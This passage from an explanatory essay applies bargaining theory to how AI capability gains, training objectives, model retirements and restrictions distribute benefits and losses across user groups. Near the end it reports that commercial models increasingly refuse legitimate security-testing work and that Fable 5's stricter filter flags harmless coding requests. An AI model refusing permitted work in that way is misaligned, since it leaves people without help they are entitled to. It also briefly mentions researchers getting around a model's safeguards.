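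Whether the Nash solution is safe therefore depends on what the developer divides. Thomson explains that the impossibility proofs rely on goods that people need in nearly fixed proportions. If goods are close enough substitutes, and people want more of each as they get richer, then nobody loses from growing supplies when people start with equal shares and trade. Different types of processor can sometimes substitute for each other, but extra processors do little for a task that has run out of memory.

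### What utilities leave out

The economist John Roemer objected that bargaining theory uses only utilities and leaves out the goods, skills and needs that produce them. Under this restriction, which economists call welfarism, two situations with the same feasible set and disagreement point must have the same outcome in utilities, however much they differ otherwise.

*Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* (Chen and Maskin, 1999) shows how much this rules out. Two people divide one unit of a good. For A, the first quarter is worth 1/2 and the remaining three quarters are worth another 1/2. For B, the first three quarters are worth 1/2 and the last quarter is worth another 1/2. However they divide the good, their utilities add up to 1, so the feasible set is symmetric. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions must therefore all give each person a utility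 of 1/2, so A gets a quarter of the good and B gets three quarters. An equal split would give A a utility of 2/3 and B a utility of 1/3, so none of the three solutions can select it.

Yoshihara (2005), in *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, considers people with different skills and tastes. One might want a rule that ensures nobody loses when someone's skill improves, and that doesn't compensate people for developing expensive tastes, which leave them less satisfied with the same goods. No bargaining solution can do both. An AI developer faces a corresponding problem. B's utility might be low because the assistant works badly in B's language or because B has become harder to please, and the feasible set looks the same in both cases.

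Letting the rule depend on the technologies as well as the feasible set does not necessarily provide a better way to protect people from loss. In Chen and Maskin's model, which allows this, two people divide a fixed supply of inputs, and each uses their share to produce something privately. Chen and Maskin require efficiency, equal utilities for people with identical utility functions, and technological monotonicity, which means that neither person loses when technology improves. Only the egalitarian solution meets all three requirements, provided it is always possible to shift a little utility from one person to the other.

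The proof resembles the one for Kalai's theorem. It starts with a problem in which the two people have identical utility functions, so the rule must treat them equally. It then reaches the original problem through a few changes in technology, some improving it and some worsening it, that all keep the same equal outcome Pareto optimal. Because neither person can lose when technology improves or gain when it worsens, an efficient rule must keep choosing that outcome. An equal split of the inputs also satisfies technological monotonicity, but it can be inefficient if production has increasing returns. With one input and diminishing returns, an equal split meets all three requirements, so the egalitarian solution is no longer the only rule that does.

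The egalitarian solution still needs common units. Chen and Maskin suggest giving the value 1 to the best outcome each person can conceive of under any possible technology. This scale would not change when the AI gained a new ability, but a developer would have to ask groups to imagine the best assistant anyone could ever build.

Goods can provide the units instead. Thomson describes rules that measure what each person gets by the amount of a fixed reference bundle they would find equally good, then make these amounts equal and as large as possible. If the bundle is 1 unit of memory and 1 of processing power, 4 tasks are worth 8 bundles to each of Alice and Bob, and the rule chooses (4, 4) before and after the upgrade. If the bundle is 1 unit of memory and 2 of processing power, Alice must always complete twice as many tasks as Bob, and the choice moves from (4.8, 2.4) to (6, 3). Nobody loses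 in either case, but Alice and Bob would disagree about the bundle just as they would about units of utility. If the bundle instead changes to match the proportions of the server's current supply, the rule becomes Dominant Resource Fairness and Bob loses.

In simple economies, a rule can also ensure that nobody loses when technology improves while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Thomson reports a result by Moulin for economies that turn one input into one output and never become less productive at a larger scale. The rule finds a hypothetical technology that produces a fixed amount of output per unit of input. Each person gets something they value exactly as much as an equal share of the input and free use of that technology. When the real technology improves, the fixed amount cannot fall, so nobody loses. Each person is also guaranteed to do at least as well as they would with an equal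 share of the input and sole use of the real technology.

### Does everyone gain in the end?

Bob's loss on the server may be temporary. If the owner adds processing power first and memory later, Bob goes from 4 tasks to 3 and then to 8 under the Nash solution. The economist John Hicks hoped in 1941 that economic progress would generally work this way. Max Corden later called this Hicksian optimism and described it as the expectation that if a society keeps pursuing efficient policies, "eventually—though not at every particular step—everyone will be better off".

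Xu and Yoshihara (2025), in *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?*, tested this hope in a model with overlapping generations. Each generation is one person who works when young and retires when old, so every period has one worker and one retiree. Everyone has the same preferences and starts with one unit of labour. Goods can be consumed or used in production, and doubling all inputs doubles output. Technology never gets worse, and the economy eventually settles into a steady state that is more productive than the first period.

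In this model, Hicksian optimism requires that young people in the steady state be at least as well off as the first young person, and old people at least as well off as the first old person. It allows losses before the steady state is reached. Xu and Yoshihara add a weak form of efficiency and a condition called individual rationality, which guarantees the old at least what they would get from consuming their savings, and the young at least what they could produce alone with only their labour.

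If the first old person has some savings and the first young person could produce something alone, no rule can satisfy all three requirements in every such economy. Market competition satisfies efficiency and individual rationality, so it must sometimes violate Hicksian optimism.

The proof uses an economy with two goods, which each person needs in fixed proportions. The young need mostly the first good, and the old need mostly the second. Technological progress greatly increases the output of the first good but barely increases the output of the second. The old are in a position like Bob's because the good they need most remains scarce.

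Xu and Yoshihara say the conflict arises because growth can take more than one path from the same first period. The outcome the rule selects in each period cannot depend on which path follows. The same problem arises with the original server, which could gain either processing power or memory. If only one path were possible, a rule could meet all three requirements.

Their summary, that the market "unavoidably" leaves some people behind, is stronger than the theorem. The proof shows that this happens in at least one economy of the kind they describe, but not how common such economies are. They also compare youth and old age separately, so a generation with a much better youth and a slightly worse old age than its ancestors would count as left behind, even if its life as a whole was better.

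Xu and Yoshihara suggest combining the market with redistribution, which a growing economy could afford. But this may violate individual rationality, because some people could end up with less than they would have had on their own. Similarly, Alice completes 4 tasks under the egalitarian solution, although she could complete 6 with half of the server's resources.

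## What does machine-learning research show about groups and model capacity?

Developers also make AI systems more capable by giving a model more parameters or more information about each case. Han and colleagues' bargaining model applies directly to this kind of growth. It describes groups that share one predictor, such as a formula a lender uses to estimate every applicant's income.

A group's risk is its average prediction error, and lower risk means higher utility. The disagreement point comes from a default predictor, such as predicting the average income for everyone. The feasible set contains the groups' risks under each predictor in some class, such as all linear formulas that use age. If the developer can also use education, every old formula is still available by giving education a weight of zero. A richer class of models therefore means a larger feasible set.

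If the prediction error is a convex function of the model's parameters, the developer doesn't need lotteries, because averaging the parameters of two models gives every group a risk no higher than a random choice between them would. This condition holds for linear and logistic regression but not for neural networks in general. Han and colleagues leave models with very large numbers of parameters to future work.

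They recommend a simple default predictor. They argue that if the default were already a compromise between the groups, a group satisfied with it would have no reason to bargain.

### Training objectives as bargaining solutions

Suppose a developer builds a model to predict income from experience and education, which are unrelated and each scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. In both groups, each unit of experience adds 3 units of income. Each unit of education adds 4 units in group B and nothing in group A. The model's inputs don't include which group a person belongs to.

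If the developer measures squared error and can use only experience, a weight of 3 is ideal for both groups. It lowers each group's risk by 9 compared with always guessing the average. If education is available too, the developer keeps the weight of 3 on experience and chooses a weight *w* for education. The reductions in risk are then

$$\text{A: } 9-w^2\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 25-(4-w)^2$$

A prefers *w* = 0 and B prefers *w* = 4. Han and colleagues match several training objectives to bargaining solutions, which give different values of *w*.

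| Training objective | Bargaining solution | Gains of A and B with experience only | Gains with education added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the smallest improvement on the default | Egalitarian | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Maximise the product of the improvements | Nash | (9, 9) | (7.52, 17.24) |
| Maximise the smallest relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (9, 9) | (6.75, 18.75) |
| Minimise the largest regret | Equal loss | (9, 9) | (5, 21) |
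| Minimise the largest risk | Rawlsian | (9, 9) | (5, 21) |

Han and colleagues propose a new objective, relative improvement, which is the fraction of its largest possible gain that a group receives. Regret is how far a group falls short of its best outcome. The last objective, group distributionally robust optimisation, compares the groups' risks without using a disagreement point. Its result here assumes that unexplained variation in income is equally large in both groups. Ordinary training, which minimises average risk, also gives (5, 21) if the groups are the same size.

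A loses under every objective except the egalitarian one, which leaves education unused and so gives B nothing from the richer class.

### Does a richer class of models benefit everyone?

Han and colleagues write that individual monotonicity guarantees that "richer function classes weakly benefit all groups in risks", meaning that no group's risk rises. The income example contradicts this, because A's gain under their criterion falls from 9 to 6.75 when the developer adds education.

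The formal statement of the axiom is correct. It protects a group only if the other group's lowest achievable risk stays the same. Education lowers that risk for B, so the axiom does not protect A here. The later sentence omits this condition and presents the guarantee as an advantage over the Nash solution, under which more expressive models may harm some groups. In this example both solutions harm A, and the Nash solution harms it less.

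The missing condition matters because new inputs and parameters usually lower the best achievable risk of more than one group. For three or more groups, Han and colleagues use Imai's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which has an even stricter condition.

They do advise developers who care most about strong monotonicity to choose the egalitarian solution. But maximising the smallest gain doesn't always guarantee that property. Suppose the ideal weight on experience is 3 for A and 1 for B, and the ideal weight on education is 0 for A and 2 for B. If the model uses only experience, maximising the smallest gain sets the weight at 1, which is best for B and gives A a gain of 5 and B a gain of 1. When education is added, both groups gain 4.5, so A's gain falls by half a unit. A strictly equal division would have avoided this loss only by giving both groups nothing when the model used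 experience alone, because a linear formula can't withhold A's gain without also withholding B's.

A richer model class can also end the conflict between groups. If the model in the first example had each person's group as an input, it could ignore education for A and give it a weight of 4 for B, for gains of (9, 25). Han and colleagues note that when one outcome gives every group its best result, all the objectives they compare select it. Much therefore depends on whether the new information helps the model tell the groups apart.

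The same distinction applies to language models. A model can tell when a question is in Yoruba, so with enough capacity it can answer well without changing its English answers. But it may not be able to tell from a medical question whether the person wants quick or careful advice, and more parameters alone do not supply that information.

### What the income data show

Han and colleagues tested their criterion on the 2018 American Community Survey. For each of the 50 US states, they predicted the logarithm of full-time employees' personal income from age, education, marital status or householder status alone. They divided workers either by sex or into white and non-white, which gave 400 configurations in total.

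The ratio between the two groups' largest possible improvements ranged from 0.04 to 3.48 across configurations, and was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27 percent of them. The imbalance was greatest when predicting the incomes of white and non-white workers from householder status, where one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 86 percent of states.

In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting income among non-white workers as among white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the default did, by 74 percent of their possible improvement. Maximising relative improvement gave both groups 57 percent of their possible improvement.

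Regret produces this result because it is measured in absolute amounts. For every unit that non-white workers could gain, white workers could gain only about 0.1. White workers get −74 percent of their possible gain, which leaves them 0.17 units short of their best outcome. Non-white workers get 82 percent of theirs, which leaves them 0.18 units short. The two regrets are almost equal even though the objective harms only white workers. Relative improvement cannot leave a group worse off than the default, as long as the default is in the class of models.

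The North Dakota comparison is a good argument for scale invariance, but it holds the feasible set fixed. Han and colleagues also fitted models with all four features, which is a real example of a richer model class. In North Dakota, the ratio of white to non-white workers' largest possible improvements rose from about 0.10 with age alone to 0.32 with all four features. More features cannot reduce either group's largest possible improvement, so white workers' must have at least roughly tripled. Individual monotonicity therefore does not protect non-white workers there. In Hawaii the ratio fell from 3.48 to 1.71, so non-white workers' largest possible improvement at least doubled, and individual monotonicity does not protect white workers.

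Han and colleagues discuss these ratios but do not say whether any group's risk was higher with four features than with one. The data are public and the models are simple, so this would be easy to check.

### Language models for several groups

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons contains an implicit rule for combining preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found, using controlled preference data, that the standard method systematically serves minority preferences less well.

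MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest group reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), this has become the de facto approach to fairness between groups with different preferences. *MPO* (2025) calls the strategy egalitarian, but warns that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and that the extra reward models require a lot of computation.

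MaxMin-RLHF is closer to the Rawlsian solution than to the egalitarian one, because it compares rewards instead of gains over a disagreement point. This is a problem when rewards are learned from comparisons, because the reward model predicts a group's choice between two answers from the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding 5 to all of group A's rewards would leave every prediction unchanged, yet A would look better off and the training would shift towards B. Measuring each group's rewards as gains over its reward for a fixed fallback would solve this.

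The size of the differences in reward is harder to interpret. A group whose members choose consistently will have larger differences than one whose members often disagree, even if both groups care equally about the answers. Equal gains in reward therefore may not be equal benefits in the groups' own view.

Other methods let the developer choose the rule. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who learn a separate reward for each party, then train one model under a Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian objective. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends building Nash or egalitarian objectives into the reward model. *Projection Optimization* (2025) allows groups to have different rules for combining several objectives, and one version searches for an outcome as close as possible to satisfying all of them.

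Nash bargaining can also guide each step of training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* applies such a method to language models. For each objective, the method finds the parameter change that would improve it most. It then combines these changes so that each objective's weight times its expected improvement is about 1. Since the weights are positive, a small enough step should improve every objective.

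This resembles a bargain in which the current model is the fallback. But it protects objectives only from one step to the next within a single training run, so a group could still do worse under a larger model trained separately.

### Wider gaps and actual losses

Most research on model size and groups measures how far one group lags behind another. A group can fall further behind while its own results improve, as in these scores from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They show the percentage of correct answers on a translated science test.

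| Model | English | Hausa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 26.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 28.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 75.4 | 19.4 |

The gap widened and then narrowed, but the Hausa score never fell. Scores in Amharic, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba also rose at both steps.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied gaps of this kind under controlled conditions. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with up to a hundred times as much computing power for the largest runs as for the smallest. Then they measured how well the models predicted written English from different countries. Their analysis assumes that the error *E* falls with computing power *F* as follows:

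$$E(F)=\alpha F^{-\beta}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{US}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\,\beta_{\text{US}}-\beta_{\text{group}}}$$

A group improves as long as its *β* is positive, but its gap with US English widens if its *β* is smaller than the US *β*. For example, if ten times the computing power cut the US error by 10 percent and another country's by 9.5 percent, the ratio of that country's error to the US error would rise by about 0.6 percent.

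Performance rose for all the varieties of English, but some gaps widened. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the relative gap grew by 0.3 to 0.8 percent for Nigerian English and 0.5 to 0.9 percent for Sri Lankan English. It shrank for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean English. The gaps changed as the models grew larger, while more training text for a model of fixed size improved all varieties almost in parallel. Countries with more English speakers online tended to benefit faster.

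*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict different demographic groups' answers to the World Values Survey in 17 countries and regions. More computing power generally improved the predictions. But general ability explained 60 percent of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian answers, and only 6 percent for Pakistani answers. The paper describes predictions for under-represented populations as improving more slowly, not getting worse.

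A model can predict a group's opinions accurately without serving the group well, and could use those predictions to ignore it. Ziems and colleagues also tested only base models, which have not yet been trained on human preferences, because that training tends to flatten differences of opinion. So their results do not show what happens during preference training, when a developer would apply a bargaining rule.

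Other studies report mixed effects on gaps between groups. In *DialectLLM* (2026), performance on dialect tasks rose with model size and levelled off among the largest models, while smaller models favoured widely used dialects such as Standard American English. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) tested AI agents in several languages and found that accuracy rose with size in most model families. The accuracy gap between languages shrank in some families and grew in others, but a larger gap doesn't show that accuracy fell in any language.

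*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) cites evidence that languages compete for a model's limited parameters, which lowers performance in all of them. More parameters should ease this competition, which is a reason to expect larger models to help every language. The training mixture matters too. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) uses results from more than 100 models trained on 23 languages to relate each language family's error to model size, the amount of data and the family's share of that data. A developer who enlarges a model but cuts a family's share could therefore cancel some or all of the benefit to that family.

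Earlier studies of classifiers disagreed about whether increasing a model's size makes some groups worse off. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues found that enlarging a model beyond the size needed to fit its training data could raise its error on minority groups, even as average error fell. In 2021 Pham and colleagues found that larger models did not harm the worst-off group under ordinary training, and often helped it.

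The clearest recent candidates for absolute losses come from comparing successive products. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored slightly below the earlier o3-high in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish on a translated knowledge test. It scored slightly higher in eight other languages, including Hindi and Yoruba. The differences are small and the models differ in more than size, so these results are weak evidence that added capacity hurt anyone.

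Small differences between languages can also come from the wording of a test. On one set of science questions, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that a small model's gap between English and Spanish fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.5 when the test used 13 phrasings of each answer option instead of one.

Some published figures cannot show whether a group has lost. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score in a language as a percentage of the same model's English score. If a language stayed at 72 while English rose from 80 to 90, the published figure would fall from 90 to 80 percent although nobody had lost. If both scores fell by the same proportion, the figure would not change. Anthropic first included multilingual tests in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these too measured the gap between English and low-resource languages.

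On this evidence, larger models often widen gaps between groups, but there is little sign that size alone makes any language or dialect group worse off. There is much less evidence about groups that want different answers to the same question, and those are the groups most likely to lose under a bargaining rule.

### How to test for losses directly

The American Community Survey would be an easy place to start. For each state and each way of dividing workers, a researcher could compare every one-feature model with the four-feature model, which makes 400 comparisons. The larger model can give any feature a weight of zero, so its feasible set contains that of each smaller model. The researcher would apply each rule to both sets and count how often a group's risk rises.

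It would be important to measure risk on people whose data were not used to fit the models. Han and colleagues' error bound allows the estimated predictor to fall further short of the best one when a group is small or has little to gain. A group might therefore lose because the model fits its small sample badly, even if the rule would protect it with unlimited data.

For language models, a stronger test would use groups who want different answers to the same prompts, such as people who want quick medical advice and people who want careful advice. The researcher would keep the groups, their utility scales and their fallback fixed, and train models of several sizes on the same data. At each size, the researcher would train many versions, each weighting the groups differently, to trace the boundary of the feasible set. Han and colleagues traced this boundary for their linear models using 10,001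 weightings.

Each rule would then select an outcome at every model size. If any group's utility fell, the rule would violate strong monotonicity. To test individual monotonicity, the researcher would also need to record each group's best outcome and look only at cases where the other groups' best outcomes had not changed. Repeating the training runs and phrasing each prompt in several ways would help separate real losses from noise.

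Held and colleagues have released all 255 of their models, so anyone can check whether a larger one predicts some variety of English worse than a smaller one. But they trained these models to predict text in general, so this check would test ordinary training, not any of the three bargaining solutions.

A larger neural network may also fail to learn a task that a smaller one could do, even if it has enough parameters to represent a solution. The researcher should therefore let the developer keep using the smaller models and include their outcomes in every larger feasible set. If a group still lost, the bargaining rule would be the cause. If a group lost only when the smaller models were unavailable, the cause would be that the larger model could not reproduce their outcomes.

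## What if a more capable system does not keep everything the old one offered?

The monotonicity axioms apply when the new feasible set contains the old one and the disagreement point stays fixed. But developers often withdraw an old model when they release its successor, and a group's alternatives to the shared assistant can change at any time.

If old options disappear, a group may lose under any rule. The rule causes the loss if the developer could still have given every group at least what it had before. Otherwise, at least one group must lose, and the rule only determines who.

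Suppose the developer starts from S and replaces the old compromise, worth (8, 6), with the short sourced answer, worth (5, 10). The blunt and careful behaviours remain. The boundary now runs in a straight line from (5, 10) to (10, 0).

| Solution | Old compromise only (S) | Both (T) | New answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8, 6) | (6.25, 8.33) | (5, 10) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (7.14, 7.14) | (6.67, 6.67) |
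| Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67) | (7.14, 7.14) | (6.67, 6.67) |

Under the Nash solution, A loses 3 units instead of 1.75. The rule is only partly responsible, because if A still got 8, B could get at most 4, so one of them had to lose. Under the other two solutions, the developer can still reach the old outcome by using the new answer in two thirds of conversations and the blunt behaviour in the rest. Nobody loses, but both groups miss the improvement they would have had if the developer had kept the old compromise.

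### Retired models

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the service, but restored it after users complained. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because later models had more of the warmth and creativity that people had valued in it, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The usage figure shows that few people would lose, but it doesn't show how much each would lose, and strong monotonicity protects every group, however small.

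Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model or objecting to changes. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Some posts gave two reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another study of the protest, describes people who had built their work around GPT-4o's particular behavior and found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable on complex tasks.

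People who use such a hashtag mostly want to keep the model, so the posts can't show how common these losses were. They do show that some users did not see a more capable model as a substitute. In another 29 percent of the posts that gave a reason, people appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision. A bargaining solution cannot address that complaint, because it depends only on what each group ends up with, not on who decided.

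A replacement can also disappear quickly. OpenAI said that users' feedback about GPT-4o had improved GPT-5.1, among other models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Developers can still use both through OpenAI's API, but Wu notes that the company removed the later version of GPT-4o from there too. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o still in the API dates from November 2024.

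Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that companies retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping these numbers, which define a model, makes it possible to bring an old model back, but users can't choose a model that the company only stores. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use that model after its retirement, but makes no such promise for others.

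### Updates that lose correct answers

An updated model can get questions wrong that the old version answered correctly, even if its average score improves. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied these losses, called negative flips, across successive versions of small open models. On a set of short programming problems, each of five updates caused between 10 and 17 negative flips. The old version had solved at most 125 of the problems in each case, so every update lost at least 8 percent of the old version's correct solutions.

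A negative flip isn't necessarily a loss for a group in the bargaining sense, because the same people may gain more from other questions that the new version gets right. A group that uses the model for one narrow task is at greater risk of an overall loss.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With a prompt that asks for the grade directly, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 55.8 percent of the time in one dataset, but its successor, GPT-5 mini, matched it only 35.6 percent of the time. With a prompt that first breaks the query into several questions, the match rate rose from 39.0 to 45.1 percent. The same update therefore hurt users of the first prompt and helped users of the second.

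Someone who could switch freely between the two prompts would still have seen performance fall from 55.8 to 45.1 percent. Yu and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts fixed, so a third prompt might have recovered the old performance. But designing and checking a new prompt takes work, which is a drawback of the update.

### Abilities that bring restrictions

Some abilities are useful to one group and dangerous to others, so a developer may limit them as its models become more capable. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and announced that it would publish the model's weights for anyone to download by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws,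 the released model solved 81 percent of tasks. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5 percent, and the previous model, K3, solved 33.3 percent.

Security testers, who attack software with its owner's permission to find flaws, got less than was possible but much more than before, so they did not lose in the sense that matters for monotonicity. Moonshot did not necessarily waste a gain either, because the model also affects the people whose systems attackers might break into. If the stronger version would have made those people worse off, releasing it would not have been an improvement for everyone, and Pareto optimality would not require it.

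Open weights also help satisfy the theory's first assumption. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so anyone who has downloaded K3 can keep it. But K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, so few people can run it on their own machines.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost access completely. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would disable both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

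Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders objected that the order disarmed defenders while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, filled the gap. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, illustrates the stakes with Mozilla's Firefox team, which had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities. But Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, so Fable 5's users lost a model they had had for only three days and kept what they had before its release.

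Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked therefore gets about what they would have got before Fable 5 existed, as long as Opus 4.8 remains available and answers.

InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes security testers who say that commercial models increasingly refuse legitimate work. Even after a company has verified them, they say, the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. If an earlier model would have answered reliably, the testers have lost something the old system offered, but the report relies on their accounts and does not compare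 versions.

### When one group's alternatives improve

Some of these testers have moved to open models that they run themselves, including Chinese ones. These models improve the testers' disagreement point, because the testers would use them if they rejected a shared commercial assistant. Groups without the skills or hardware to run open models don't get this benefit.

Suppose group B's fallback in S rises from 0 to 4 while A's stays at 0. The assistant's possible behaviours and the utility scale stay the same.

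| Solution | Fallbacks (0, 0) | Fallbacks (0, 4) | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8, 6) | (6, 7) | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (5.03, 7.48) | 1.63 |
| Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67) | (4, 8) | 2.67 |

If A gets *x* on the long stretch of the boundary, B gets 10 − *x*/2 and now gains only 6 − *x*/2. The Nash solution maximises *x*(6 − *x*/2), which peaks at *x* = 6. The egalitarian solution sets *x* = 6 − *x*/2, which gives *x* = 4. A's best outcome falls from 10 to 8.67 because B must now get at least 4, and B's largest possible gain is 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group the same share of its largest possible gain, here 58 percent.

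A loses under all three rules, and loses most under the egalitarian solution, even though that rule fully protects A when the feasible set grows. Small changes may have no effect under the Nash solution, which stays at the corner (8, 6) until B's fallback exceeds 2. A's loss comes from the unequal improvement in fallbacks, since if A's fallback also rose to 4, A would get 8, 6.95 and 6.67 under the three rules, no less than before.

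A rule satisfies disagreement-point monotonicity if a group never loses when its own fallback improves and nothing else changes. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, trace work on such properties to papers by William Thomson, Peter Wakker, Zvi Livne and Walter Bossert between 1987 and 1994. With two groups, all three solutions satisfy disagreement-point monotonicity. Under the Nash solution, a higher fallback for B subtracts the same amount from B's gain at every outcome. This removes a larger proportion of a small gain than of a large one, so the solution never moves to an outcome that gives B less. If the outcome is Pareto optimal both before and after the change, any improvement for B comes at A's expense.

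With three groups, B's better alternative may help or hurt someone else, depending on the solution. Suppose group C wants the same behaviour as B but can't run its own model. The developer can mix a behaviour worth (1, 0, 0) to A, B and C with one worth (0, 1, 1), and can withhold benefits from any group. When every fallback is 0, the Nash solution gives C 0.67. When B's fallback rises to 0.5, C's utility rises to 0.79, because the developer must use the second behaviour more often to satisfy B. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, C stays at 0.5. Under the egalitarian solution, C falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because every group must gain the same amount over its fallback and B now gains only 0.25.

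The egalitarian solution has an advantage if nobody knows whose fallback will improve. Suppose that either B's or A's fallback in S will rise to 4, and that each group judges a rule by the smaller of its two possible gains. The Nash solution would choose (6, 7) if B's fallback rises and (8, 6) if A's does, so A is sure to gain only 4 and B only 3. If the groups agreed in advance on (5, 7.5) and (8.5, 4.5) instead, A would be sure to gain 4.5 and B 3.5.

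Bossert and Peters show when a rule never leaves such an improvement unused, assuming that a little utility can always be shifted between groups. The rule must be Pareto optimal, and moving from one disagreement point to another must never increase one group's gain while reducing another's. The egalitarian solution meets this condition because it gives every group the same gain, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not. In the example, the egalitarian solution guarantees both groups a gain of 4.

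### When alternatives get worse

AI could also worsen a group's alternatives. If it took over some of the work that members of group B are paid for, they would have worse job prospects to fall back on if they rejected an AI system's terms.

If B's fallback in S drops from 4 to 0, the changes in the table above are reversed. B's payoff falls from 7 to 6 under the Nash solution, from 7.48 to 6.67 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and from 8 to 6.67 under the egalitarian solution, even though the assistant can still do everything it could before.

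A worse job market would probably also lower B's utility whatever the assistant did. If every outcome, including the fallback, became worth 2 units less to B, each rule would leave B 2 units worse off and A unchanged. The developer could compensate B only by taking something from A.

Whether lost career prospects belong in the fallback depends on what the groups are bargaining over. If they are bargaining over one company's assistant, other companies' systems will affect the job market anyway, so B's fallback gets worse whatever the groups agree. If they could bargain over AI development as a whole, disagreement would mean stopping it. The fallback would then stay the same, and worse careers would be part of the outcome the rule selects. A strongly monotonic rule would have to offset that harm with other benefits or choose a different path of development.

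### Which losses could a different rule have prevented?

The withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a failure of choice, because OpenAI could have kept serving the model. It restored GPT-4o and served it for months afterwards. The final retirement is harder to classify, because serving an old model uses resources that a newer one needs. But a company that can serve only one of them can still keep the old one, so strong monotonicity would rule out a replacement that leaves some group worse off. Only a change outside the company's control, such as a sharp rise in the cost of computing, would make the loss unavoidable.

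Losses from updates can also be avoided while the old version exists, and Sheng and Lu tested a method that sends the riskiest questions back to it. The Fable 5 shutdown is different because the government's order removed the option of continuing as before. No bargaining rule could have preserved foreign customers' access, and all other customers lost access too because Anthropic had no way to check nationality.

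When B's fallback improves, the reason A loses depends on the size of the improvement. If the fallback rises to 4, B's old share under any of the three solutions is still better than its fallback, so a rule could have kept the old outcome. None of the three does, because they depend only on the current options and fallbacks, not on what each group had before. If the fallback rises to 7, B would reject its old share. A could then get at most 6, less than it had under any of the three solutions, so A would lose under every rule that gives B a reason to stay.

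## How else can a group be protected from loss?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can leave a group worse off than before because they ignore what the group already had. A developer who prefers one of these rules can account for this by using the last agreement as the new disagreement point. The developer can also compensate groups for their losses, or have the AI behave differently for each group so that there is less to bargain over.

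### Starting from the last agreement

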